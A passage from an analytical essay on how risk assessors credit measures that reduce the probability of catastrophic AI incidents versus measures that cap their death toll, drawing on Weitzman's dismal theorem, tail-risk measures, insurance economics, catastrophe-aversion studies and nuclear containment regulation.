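| Expected deaths | 5,800 | 12,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented by halving the chance | 2,900 | 6,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented by the cap | 1,800 | 6,900 |

The first analyst should prefer to halve the chance of an incident, and the second should prefer the cap. A record of 100 incidents probably would not show which analyst is right, since the first expects about 6 of them to kill more than 10,000 people and the second expects about 9. Moving from the first analyst's estimate to the second's roughly doubles the value of prevention but nearly quadruples the value of the cap. The cap is harder to value because its benefit comes entirely from incidents that kill more than 100,000 people, which make up less than 1% of incidents on either estimate.

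### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the worst outcomes can matter more to a cost-benefit analysis than everything else in it. His argument rests on a mathematical result known as the dismal theorem, in which losses are losses of consumption, meaning what people have to live on after climate damage.

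The model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries later. Consumption is 1 now and an uncertain amount *C* later. Weitzman asks how much consumption society would give up now for each guaranteed extra unit later, and the standard answer is

$$E[M] = \beta\,E[C^{-\eta}]$$

where β is the weight on the future and η measures risk aversion. The higher η is, the faster an extra unit of consumption gains value as people get poorer. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

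- The growth of consumption, *y* = ln *C*, has a distribution whose spread *s* is unknown.
- Before seeing any data, the analyst gives *s* a probability density proportional to $s^{-k}$, so very large values are unlikely but not impossible.
- The analyst has only a finite number of observations, *n*.
- People remain averse to risk however poor they become, and consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

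Because the spread might be very large, the analyst has to average over many possible distributions, including very wide ones. In the resulting mixture, the probability density of a collapse of size |*y*| falls only as a power law, $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The value of an extra unit of consumption in such a collapse grows exponentially, as $e^{\eta |y|}$. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum over ever larger collapses grows without limit and E[*M*] is infinite. More data make *n* larger and the tail thinner, but E[*M*] remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

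If growth followed a normal distribution with a known spread, E[*M*] would be finite. Weitzman stresses that this distribution and the analyst's can be almost impossible to tell apart by looking at ordinary outcomes. With many observations, they look nearly identical except in their tails.

Weitzman keeps the amount society should pay finite by adding a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor is derived from the value society places on its own survival, measured by how much it would pay to lower the chance of its destruction. If η is 2, the analysis has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption when that value is 100 times consumption per person, and up to 99.9% when it is 1,000 times. E[*M*] is then finite, but it can grow without limit as this value rises, and nobody knows what the value should be.

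The version without a floor treats the two kinds of safety measure very differently. Halving the probability of every collapse leaves E[*M*] infinite, but a measure that guaranteed a minimum level of consumption would make it finite. It would have to be a real guarantee, because even a tiny chance that the measure failed would make E[*M*] infinite again. (Infinite losses raise further difficulties when the worst case is extinction.)

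The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought that the assumptions were very strong. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows with a simpler model that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the result. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to $c^k$, where this *k* is a new quantity and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. With η greater than 1, expected utility is finite whenever

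$$k + 2 - \eta > 0$$

So it is finite if *k* is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but not if *k* is 1 and η is 3.5. It is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus also compared the model with two databases of past collapses in consumption and found that their tails didn't seem fat enough.

Nordhaus also considers Weitzman's treatment of zero consumption unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society with Weitzman's utility function would pay this for any chance of an impact, even one of $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when avoiding them is ruinously expensive.

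Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every option and shouldn't affect the choice. Nordhaus suggests testing whether the tail matters to a decision by including rarer and rarer events. For example, a planner deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings could consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then add those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance soon settles, the planner can safely stop. If it settles slowly, the tail matters a lot, and if it never settles, there is no best policy. On this test, measure B has no value until the assessor includes events with a 0.1% chance, at which point it reduces expected deaths by 5,495.

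Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds that only some of the criticisms succeed. Several economists had objected that an infinite E[*M*] concerns only the first tiny sacrifice, so it implies that society should transfer something to the future, but the best amount can still be finite. Millner replies that this objection assumes society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Real climate policies only change the odds, and even a strong policy may leave some chance of catastrophe.

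Millner extends the model to such policies. Let *g* measure how quickly the probability of extreme warming falls as the temperature rises, and let γ measure how steeply damage rises with temperature. Expected welfare is finite only if

$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

With *g* and γ both equal to 2, values that Millner takes from published models, the condition fails once η is 1.5 or more. An η of 1.5 is only moderate risk aversion, so the theorem can still apply when the model includes policies.

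Millner accepts the criticism of the utility function. A more general family of utility functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, and for plausible settings the tails make little difference. But choosing the function means deciding how bad a near-total collapse would be, which Millner regards as an ethical and empirical question that climate economists have neglected. Assessors of AI risk face the same question even if they don't believe in infinite losses, because any method that combines small and enormous losses into one number depends on how bad the enormous ones are.

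### Value at risk and the tail mean

Banks and insurers deal with large losses by using measures that look only at the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the smallest loss that has no more than a chosen probability *q* of being exceeded:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_q = \min\{x : P(X > x) \le q\}$$

If *q* is 1%, value at risk separates the worst 1% of outcomes from the rest. It doesn't depend on how bad outcomes beyond that point are. The tail mean does, because it is the average loss in the worst share *q*:

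$$\mathrm{TM}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$$

The tail mean is also called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. Haimes notes that it is essentially the same as the partitioned method's average for the rarest range, and that value at risk is the boundary of that range.

For measure A, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.05% with 10 million deaths, the 0.45% with 100,000, and another 0.5% with 1,000. Multiplying and adding gives 5,455, and dividing by 1% gives a tail mean of 545,500. The other results follow in the same way:

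| Score (deaths) | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value at risk, worst 0.1% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Value at risk, worst 0.05% | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 4,505,000 |
| Tail mean, worst 1% | 1,090,000 | 545,500 | 540,500 |
| Tail mean, worst 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 5,050,000 | 4,505,000 |
| Tail mean, worst 0.05% | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 4,505,000 |

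Value at risk shows no benefit from either measure at 1% or 0.1%. At 0.05%, measure A scores far better than measure B on value at risk, but the tail mean puts B far ahead and shows no benefit from A. Measure A halves the chance of 10 million deaths, but the remaining chance is still enough to fill the worst 0.05% of outcomes. A tail mean with a very small *q* can therefore miss the benefit of making the worst incident half as likely. This is the opposite bias to that of a fixed damage threshold, which can miss the benefit of saving millions of lives if the damage stays above the threshold.

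The gap between A and B on the tail mean depends on the cut-off, *q*. The two measures tie if *q* is 10% or more, because the worst 10% of outcomes includes every incident. Measure B is ahead by less than 1% when *q* is 1%, by about 11% when *q* is 0.1%, and by more than half when *q* is 0.05%.

If measure B left 4.6 million deaths in the worst incident instead of 4.505 million, the ranking would depend on the cut-off. Measure A would be better on expected deaths (5,495 against 5,590) and on the worst 1% (545,500 against 550,000), but measure B would still be better on the worst 0.1% (4.6 million against 5.05 million). An assessor could therefore justify either measure by choosing the cut-off.

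The mathematician Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a way to judge such scores in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They call a measure of risk ρ coherent if it meets four conditions, which can be written for losses *X* and *Y* as follows:

- **Monotonicity:** if *X* is never greater than *Y*, then ρ(*X*) ≤ ρ(*Y*).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain loss *c* raises the risk by exactly *c*, so ρ(*X* + *c*) = ρ(*X*) + *c*.
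- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every loss by a positive number λ multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λ*X*) = λρ(*X*).
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two losses together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(*X* + *Y*) ≤ ρ(*X*) + ρ(*Y*).

Value at risk fails the last condition. Suppose that two AI systems each have an independent 0.8% chance of causing 1 million deaths. With a 1% cut-off, each system's value at risk is zero, because its chance of causing any deaths is below 1%. But the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1.6%, so their combined value at risk is 1 million deaths. A regulator who approved each system on its own score would miss the combined risk.

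The tail mean meets all four conditions. In this example it is 800,000 for each system and about 1,006,000 for the two together, so the sum of the separate scores is a safe upper limit. Meeting the conditions is a good reason to prefer the tail mean to value at risk, but not to expected loss, which also meets all four.

### Is the average at fault, or the loss scale?

Defenders of expected value can accept all of these calculations and still reject the tail mean. They would first separate the analysis of a risk from the decision about it, as Paté-Cornell does. The analyst estimates the probabilities of different losses without letting anyone's preferences influence the estimates. The decision maker then supplies a scale of how bad each loss is and chooses the option with the lowest expected disutility. If the scale makes 10 million deaths more than 100 times as bad as 100,000, it already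 gives the tail extra weight, and adding more would count the same concern twice. If every death is equally bad, measures A and B are equally good, and the differences between their curves are no reason to prefer either.

The argument for expected utility applies even to a choice that someone makes only once, which also answers Haimes's point that managers care about the case in front of them. The argument relies on conditions for consistent preferences, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, rather than on good and bad luck averaging out over many similar cases.

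If expected deaths give a ranking that seems wrong, the fault is in the loss scale. Someone who finds large disasters disproportionately bad shouldn't use a plain count of deaths. The reporting may also be at fault, because an assessor who publishes only the score prevents readers from applying their own loss scale.

Readers don't need to agree on an exact scale of harm to rank measures A and B. The two measures have the same expected deaths, and measure A's tail mean is at least as high as measure B's at every cut-off. Measure B is therefore better on any scale where each additional death is worse than the one before. In Rheinberger and Treich's terms, measure A leaves the "more catastrophic" distribution. How steeply harm should rise with the number of deaths affects only the size of the gap between these two measures.

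The tail mean implies its own strange loss scale. It counts every death in the worst 1% of outcomes equally and gives no weight to deaths in the other 99%. A measure that prevented every small and large incident in the running example would reduce expected deaths by 990, but the mean of the worst 0.1% would stay at 10 million. There is also no principled reason to choose 1% over 0.1%.

A tail mean also depends more heavily on scarce data than expected loss does. Expected loss uses the same uncertain probabilities, but it also includes frequent losses, for which there may be decent records. Researchers would need records of thousands of decades to estimate the mean of the worst 0.1% from experience alone.

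A further difficulty arises when decisions come in stages, such as whether to release an AI model and later whether to shut it down. Analysts usually draw the choices as a tree and work backwards from the last one, replacing each branch with its expected value. This doesn't work for the tail mean, because whether an outcome is among the worst 1% depends on what could happen on all the other branches, so the planner can't settle one branch at a time. Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert (2000) try to get round this problem in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events*.

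The case for using expected value to choose between A and B is convincing once the probabilities and the loss scale are known.

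## Should one large loss count for more than many small ones?

Measures A and B score the same only if every death adds the same harm, so the credit for measure B depends on whether the last million deaths in a disaster are worse than the first million. Economists have studied a household version of this problem since the 1970s, asking how much someone who dislikes risk should spend on making a loss smaller and how much on making it less likely.

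*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. A sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire, while a stronger door is self-protection against burglary. Measure B is self-insurance on the scale of a society, and measure A is self-protection.

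### What a cautious person buys

Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, set out the standard model. A person has wealth *w* and a probability *p* of losing *L*. The function *u* gives the value the person places on each level of final wealth. If the person is risk-averse, *u* flattens as wealth rises. Someone who buys self-insurance chooses an amount *y* to spend, and the loss shrinks to *L*(*y*):

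$$\max_y\; p\,u\big(w-y-L(y)\big) + (1-p)\,u(w-y)$$

Someone who buys self-protection chooses an amount *x*, and the probability falls to *p*(*x*):

$$\max_x\; p(x)\,u(w-x-L) + \big(1-p(x)\big)\,u(w-x)$$

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance but may buy less self-protection. Self-insurance leaves the person poorer if nothing goes wrong and richer if the loss happens, a trade that appeals more to people who are more risk-averse. Self-protection leaves the person poorer in both cases. It makes the worst outcome worse, because a person who suffers the loss anyway is out *L* plus the money spent trying to avoid it.

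Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives an example. A person with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. The last row of the table adds another option, which is to spend the same 30 on self-insurance at a fair price, meaning that it saves exactly 30 on average:

| Choice | Chance of the loss | Wealth after a loss | Wealth without a loss | Expected wealth |
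|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% | 100 | 200 | 135 |
| Self-protection | 35% | 70 | 170 | 135 |
| Self-insurance | 65% | 116 | 170 | 135 |

Self-insurance narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 100 to 54 without changing the average. Briys and Schlesinger proved in 1990 that fairly priced self-insurance always narrows the spread in this way, and that self-protection doesn't. In Peter's example, self-protection leaves the variance unchanged, but the less likely outcome used to be a good one (200) and is now a bad one (70). Some risk-averse people would accept that change. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse it, though they would buy the self-insurance.

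This puzzle is less of a problem for prevention when losses are rare. Peter reports a 1999 result by Jullien, Salanié and Salanié that greater risk aversion raises self-protection if the chance of loss is below some threshold and lowers it otherwise, with the threshold depending on the people being compared. Suppose the chance of losing 100 is only 10%, and the person can spend 5 on halving either the chance (self-protection) or the loss (self-insurance). The person with logarithmic utility now prefers either measure to doing nothing. To this person, doing nothing is worth a certain 186.6, self-protection 188.1 and self-insurance 189.3.

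Every risk-averse person would prefer self-insurance to self-protection when the two cost the same and prevent the same expected loss. Self-insurance leaves a smaller but more probable loss, so the outcomes are less spread out. Measure B has the same advantage over measure A if society is averse to large death tolls.

Results about how much more a cautious person would *spend* depend more on the model's assumptions. The standard model assumes that people pay for safety when it takes effect, but they usually pay in advance. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, split the model into two periods and found that self-insurance and self-protection then respond similarly when utility becomes more sharply curved. Spending on either rises only if the person has enough to live on in the first period. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*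 finds that fair pricing and risk aversion also work quite differently for a country without an insurance market than for a household.

People might also value the two kinds of measure differently just because one sounds better. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*. They gave each participant £10 in real money and a known or uncertain chance of losing all of it. Some participants bid to cut the chance of the loss to zero (self-protection), and others bid to cut the loss itself to zero (self-insurance). Either purchase guaranteed the £10, and the researchers found no evidence that people valued them differently. Shogren had found higher bids for self-protection in an earlier experiment, but there self-protection also secured a prize that self-insurance didn't.

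### When the measure might not work

Sprinklers may fail in a fire. Briys, Schlesinger and von der Schulenburg (1991) showed in *Reliability of Risk Management* that Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result for self-insurance need not hold for measures that might fail. A more risk-averse person may buy less of an unreliable measure, because the worst outcome is now to pay for it and still suffer the full loss.

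Suppose a person with 200 has a 10% chance of losing 180 and can spend 9 on protection. A reliable measure always halves the loss, while an unreliable one removes all of it half of the time and otherwise does nothing. Expected wealth is 182 with either measure or with no protection.

| Choice | Possible final wealth | Utility ln *w* | Utility −1/*w*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 (10%) or 200 (90%) | | |
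| Reliable measure | 101 (10%) or 191 (90%) | Buys | Buys |
| Unreliable measure | 11 (5%) or 191 (95%) | Buys | Refuses |

The person in the last column is more risk-averse and refuses the unreliable measure, because having 11 is so much worse than having 20. The unreliable measure is really self-protection, since it halves the chance of losing 180 without reducing the size of that loss. An assessor who calls a measure damage-limiting should therefore check whether it reliably reduces the damage or has a chance of removing all of it. A shutdown mechanism that stops a failing AI system either completely or not at all is of the second type.

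### Measures A and B on different harm scales

To apply this to deaths, we need a scale of how bad each death toll is. A simple family of scales raises the number of deaths *x* to a power α:

$$H = \sum_{i} p_i\,x_i^{\alpha}$$

If α is 1, *H* is expected deaths. If α is 2, 10 million deaths count 10,000 times as much as 100,000 deaths, and if α is 0.5, they count only 10 times as much. If α is 0, every incident counts the same however many people it kills, so *H* is the chance of an incident.

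The table shows how much of the total harm each measure removes. The last column is an all-or-nothing version of measure B. It has a 54.95% chance of saving everyone in the worst incident and otherwise saves nobody, so it prevents the same 5,495 expected deaths as B.

| α | Measure A | Measure B | All-or-nothing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
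| 1.5 | 50% | 69% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 55% |

Measure A halves the probability of every incident, so it removes half of the harm on every scale. The share that Measure B removes ranges from zero to 80%, depending on the scale, and would approach 100% at higher values of α. When deaths are squared, the worst incident accounts for 99.9% of all harm, so a measure that acts only on that incident can remove a large share of the harm. That incident accounts for only 36% when the scale uses the square root of deaths.

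Reliability matters most when the scale is steep. If α is 2, the all-or-nothing version of measure B loses nearly all of B's lead over A. If α is 0.5, the all-or-nothing version does better than the dependable one, because saving everyone some of the time is then worth more than saving about half of them every time.

Measure B could also be unreliable in a more ordinary way, either cutting the worst toll to 4.505 million as planned or doing nothing. If the measures are scored on expected deaths, B would have to work every time to match a perfectly reliable measure A, but if deaths are squared, it would only have to work about 63% of the time.

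### Do people mind large disasters more?

Rheinberger and Treich define attitudes to catastrophe by comparing risks with the same expected number of deaths. They call a distribution of deaths *d* more catastrophic than another, *d*′, if

$$E[f(d)] \le E[f(d')]$$

for every concave function *f*, which means that *d* is more spread out around the same average. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out distribution, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference. In the family of scales above, α is greater than 1 for someone who is catastrophe-averse and less than 1 for someone who is catastrophe-accepting.

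Sunstein describes three environmental problems that each have 200 expected deaths: a certain 200 deaths, a 50% chance of 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. If harm is the square of the number of deaths, the expected harms are 40,000, 80,000 and 40 billion. If harm is the square root, they are 14, 10 and 0.014, so the ranking reverses. Sunstein worries that governments may in practice deal with the possible catastrophe last, because people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

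It is sometimes better to risk losing everyone at once. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, and argued that they should all take the same one. Each person's chance of survival is the same as if they split up, but it is far less likely that some will be left to grieve for the others. In contrast, the US president and vice president don't fly together, because the country would suffer if it lost both at once.

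Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe-averse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seem to accept a larger total toll from many small accidents more readily than a smaller toll from rare, severe ones. Most experiments have found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

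In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff offered people a choice between a certain loss of life and a gamble that might kill more people or nobody. He varied the probabilities and the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and in every version at least 70% of the participants chose the gamble. In 1984 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

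Later transport studies found much the same. In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents, while about 40% of public administrators took each side and the rest were indifferent.

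Of these studies, Rheinberger's 2010 experiment comes closest to the choice between measures A and B. It asked people to trade off the frequency of road accidents against the number of deaths. Their answers fit a harm scale with α at 0.84, on which measure B would remove about 40% of the harm in the running example and measure A would remove 50%. But the experiment was about a handful of road deaths a year, and nothing in it supports using the same exponent for 10 million deaths.

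Attitudes also vary with the hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread and can't control. An AI catastrophe is probably more like a nuclear accident than a car crash in this respect, so a survey about AI might well find aversion too.

Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. The choices about deaths are all hypothetical, because experimenters can't make them real. Participants have to act as social planners, which few of them have done before, and ignore what their decisions would cost. Most of the choice problems involve fewer than 1,000 people.

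The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In a problem posed by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between a certain 400 deaths and a gamble. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% when they were described in terms of deaths. When Druckman later described them both ways, 43% chose the certain option. An exponent estimated from answers like these could easily be above or below 1.

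The reason people accept catastrophes also matters. One explanation is psychophysical numbing, in which people feel less for each additional death as the total rises, so 1,000 deaths might feel less than ten times as bad as 100. That seems a poor reason to give measure B less credit, because the last victims of a disaster lose as much as the first.

Slovic and colleagues (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. An AI incident that killed 1,000 people could do further harm to society if it suggested that similar systems were unsafe. Measure A would prevent half of these signals, while measure B would prevent none. But a signal can also be useful if people act on it in time.

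### Fair shares of risk

Rheinberger and Treich suspect that fairness is the main reason people accept catastrophes. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophe can conflict with sharing risk equally. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. Under one policy, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, while under another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death. The second is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that the village loses both doctors.

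The mathematics is short. If *pᵢ* is person *i*'s chance of dying and the chances are independent, the variance of the number of deaths is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2$$

For a fixed number of expected deaths, the last sum is smallest, and the variance therefore largest, when everyone has the same chance of dying.

Fairness explains at least one of the results in favour of catastrophe acceptance. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a low dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give 50 islanders a higher dose, leaving those 50 with a 5% chance and the others with a 15% chance. All but one chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths varies more with equal doses, but the variance is 9 instead of 8.75. It's hard to believe that anyone chose equal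 doses because of that difference.

Keeney's conflict is also much too small to matter in choosing between measures A and B. Suppose 8 billion people each had the same independent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths was 5,495. The death toll would almost always be between about 5,270 and 5,720. In the running example, millions of people die together because one event kills them all, not because the risk is shared fairly. If everyone is equally likely to be a victim, A and B both leave each person with about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying over the decade, so neither is fairer.

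Fairness can still affect how much credit a real damage-limiting measure gets, because somebody has to decide who receives the vaccines or the backup power. If a stockpile protected only rich countries, an assessor who cared about equal chances would give it less credit than one who counted only the lives saved.

Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. They would rather toss a coin to decide whether Ann and Bob both live or both die than toss it to decide which one of them dies. So they prefer the more catastrophic option, and that preference is harder to reconcile with giving measure B extra credit.

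The same coin toss provides an argument against catastrophe aversion. Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of dying, whether the coin kills both or neither of them, or exactly one. A catastrophe-averse planner would pay to make sure that exactly one died. If Ann and Bob had to cover the cost and each cared only about their own prospects, the planner would make both of them worse off. Rheinberger and Treich note that catastrophe-sensitive welfare measures violate the Pareto principle because they can reject an option that everyone affected prefers. The villagers can reasonably reply that they are affected too.

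### Are bunched deaths worse?

Stefánsson asks why a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people was a catastrophe, when few people would use that word for the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. Stefánsson compares three definitions of a catastrophe without choosing between them.

The philosopher Martin Peterson counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value to the decision maker falls below some threshold. Whether many small losses amount to a catastrophe then depends on what counts as one outcome. If a government raised the speed limit and 155 more people died over four months, we could treat their deaths as one catastrophe or as many separate accidents. An assessor could also treat a thousand small incidents caused by the same flawed AI model as one outcome. As with any fixed threshold, measure B's credit also depends on where the threshold is set.

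Keeney's definition compares risks instead of outcomes. A probability *p* of *k* deaths is more catastrophic than a probability *p*′ of *k*′ deaths if

$$pk = p'k' \quad \text{and} \quad k > k'$$

Rheinberger and Treich's definition extends this to risks with many possible outcomes, and under it measure A leaves a more catastrophic risk than measure B. Stefánsson's main objection is that the definition needs precise probabilities, which nobody has for AI. The definition also only ranks risks by how catastrophic they are, so a catastrophe-neutral assessor could accept the ranking and still give A and B equal credit.

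The legal scholar Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as involving a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". The Kaprun accident arguably fits this definition, and the road deaths don't. But an AI incident that killed 4.505 million people would fit it as well as one that killed 10 million. Under this definition, measure A halves the chance of a catastrophe, while measure B makes one less deadly but no less likely.

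Stefánsson also points out that an expected-utility maximiser has no special concern for catastrophes as Peterson defines them. Crossing the threshold makes no difference by itself, because only how bad each outcome is counts. Such a person can still give measure B more credit than A, but only if they judge 10 million deaths to be more than 2.2 times as bad as 4.505 million.

The best reason to count one large loss for more than many small ones is that a large loss can destroy things that small losses leave intact. A village with two doctors can cope with losing one but not both. Stefánsson suggests that this kind of destabilisation is often what makes a loss catastrophic, and that "fatalities" in Keeney's definition should therefore stand for losses of any kind.

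If so, an assessor can often include the extra harm in the death toll without changing the scale. Suppose that 10 million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and food supplies and so kill another 5 million people, while 4.505 million deaths would not. Expected deaths without any measure rise to 15,990. Measure A prevents 7,995 of them and measure B prevents 10,495, so B scores well above A even though every death counts the same. Adding the 5 million and then squaring the total to allow for social breakdown would count the same harm twice.

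## How do nuclear regulators credit containment?

The containment building around a nuclear reactor, a thick shell of steel or concrete, is a damage-limiting measure that regulators have scored for decades. It doesn't stop the fuel from overheating and melting, but it can keep the radioactive material inside if the fuel does melt. Counting only meltdowns would give the building no credit, so US regulators also count how often a lot of radioactive material escapes.

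### Two frequencies

A full nuclear risk assessment covers core damage (Level 1), releases of radioactive material (Level 2) and harm to people and the environment (Level 3). *Severe Accident Risks*, a 1990 study of five plants by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covered all three levels and calculated overall risk as an expected loss, the product of accident frequencies and consequences.

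The NRC stops before Level 3 for most decisions about existing plants. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, relies on two frequencies. Core damage frequency is the expected number of core-damage accidents per year of reactor operation. Large early release frequency counts only the accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment, before people nearby have had time to shelter or leave, and could soon make them ill.

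The NRC uses core damage frequency as a substitute for a nearby resident's risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and large early release frequency for the risk of dying soon after one. Its safety goals set the acceptable level of these risks at 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Plant owners may compare their plants with the health goals directly, but they would then need a Level 3 assessment, and the NRC would have to examine the assessment's extra assumptions and uncertainties.

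A stronger containment building earns no credit on core damage frequency but full credit on large early release frequency, which halves if the building prevents half of all large early releases. *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997), a policy paper from the head of the NRC's staff, therefore treats large early release frequency as the measure of how well a plant limits the damage from an accident.

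The second frequency still leaves out some of what containment does. The NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* generally scores a building that fails late the same as one that never fails, because people have had time to leave. A late failure does count if an earthquake or high winds have blocked the evacuation. A late release can also contaminate land for years, which the score doesn't measure.

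At some points while a reactor is shut down, its containment doesn't work at all. Callan points out that the two frequencies are then essentially the same. The NRC suggests that owners could make up for this with better prevention, by meeting a core damage guideline of 10 accidents per million reactor-years instead of the usual 100.

We can score measures A and B in the same way by treating any AI incident as core damage and any incident that kills more than 100,000 people as a large release. Measure A halves both frequencies, but measure B changes neither, because the worst incident still kills far more than 100,000 people. Measure B is like moving half of the neighbours away from a reactor, which changes only the Level 3 results. Adding a second frequency therefore gives credit to measures that stop an accident from becoming large, but not to measures that shrink an accident that still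 ends up large.

### The acceptance guidelines

The NRC applies the two frequencies when the owner of a plant asks to change something in its licence. Some changes would slightly raise the risk, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives the following guidelines for them, here in accidents per million reactor-years:

| NRC's usual response | Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases |
|---|---|---|
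| Considers the change without requiring the plant's total | Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Considers it only if the plant's total is low enough | 1 to 10 (total below 100) | 0.1 to 1 (total below 10) |
| Does not normally consider it | More than 10 | More than 1 |

The NRC describes these boundaries as indicative and reviews requests more closely when they fall near a boundary. An increase of 1 core-damage accident per million reactor-years is also about the smallest that analysts can detect with the models. Callan warns that minor changes in how analysts run the calculation can easily move the result by more than that.

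Plant owners have to satisfy both columns, so the NRC would not normally consider a change that added 20 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, even if it also strengthened the containment enough to reduce large releases and the expected number of deaths fell. Owners objected in the 1990s that the core damage guideline was much stricter than the health goals required. The NRC staff kept it because the Commission wanted to prevent core damage and to maintain a balance between prevention and damage limitation. US regulators thus ask for more prevention than their own goals for protecting the public would justify.

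Regulators have not always been so strict about substituting containment for prevention. One rule required designers to show that if a large airliner hit a new reactor, either the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact. Designers could therefore satisfy the rule by limiting the damage instead of preventing it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC has selected the rule for expiry.

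### Why a containment ratio can mislead

The five plants in *Severe Accident Risks* show why both frequencies are useful. Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, which have boiling-water reactors, had lower estimated core damage frequencies than Surry, Sequoyah and Zion. But if the core did melt, their containments were much more likely to fail early than the large-volume ones at Surry and Zion. The two boiling-water plants would therefore have ranked first on core damage frequency alone but last on containment performance after a meltdown.

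The second assessor would be using the conditional containment failure probability, which is the share of core-damage accidents in which the containment fails:

$$\text{CCFP} = \frac{\text{frequency of core damage with containment failure}}{\text{frequency of core damage}}$$

This is the same kind of conditional probability as the *g* in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' extinction formula. Around 1990, the NRC's staff proposed limiting it to about 0.1 for the next generation of large reactors. They defined failure as uncontrollable leakage substantially greater than the design allows for. In June 1990 the Commission approved 0.1 as a basis for guidance, but told the staff not to impose it as a requirement or let it discourage accident prevention (Taylor, 1992, *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences, and the Definition of Containment*).

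An invented case shows how a limit on this ratio could discourage prevention. Suppose a plant would have 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and its building would contain 90 of them:

| Per million reactor-years | Core-damage accidents | Contained | Not contained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Prevent 50 that the building would have contained | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
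| Prevent half of each kind | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Add 100 that the building contains | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0.05 |

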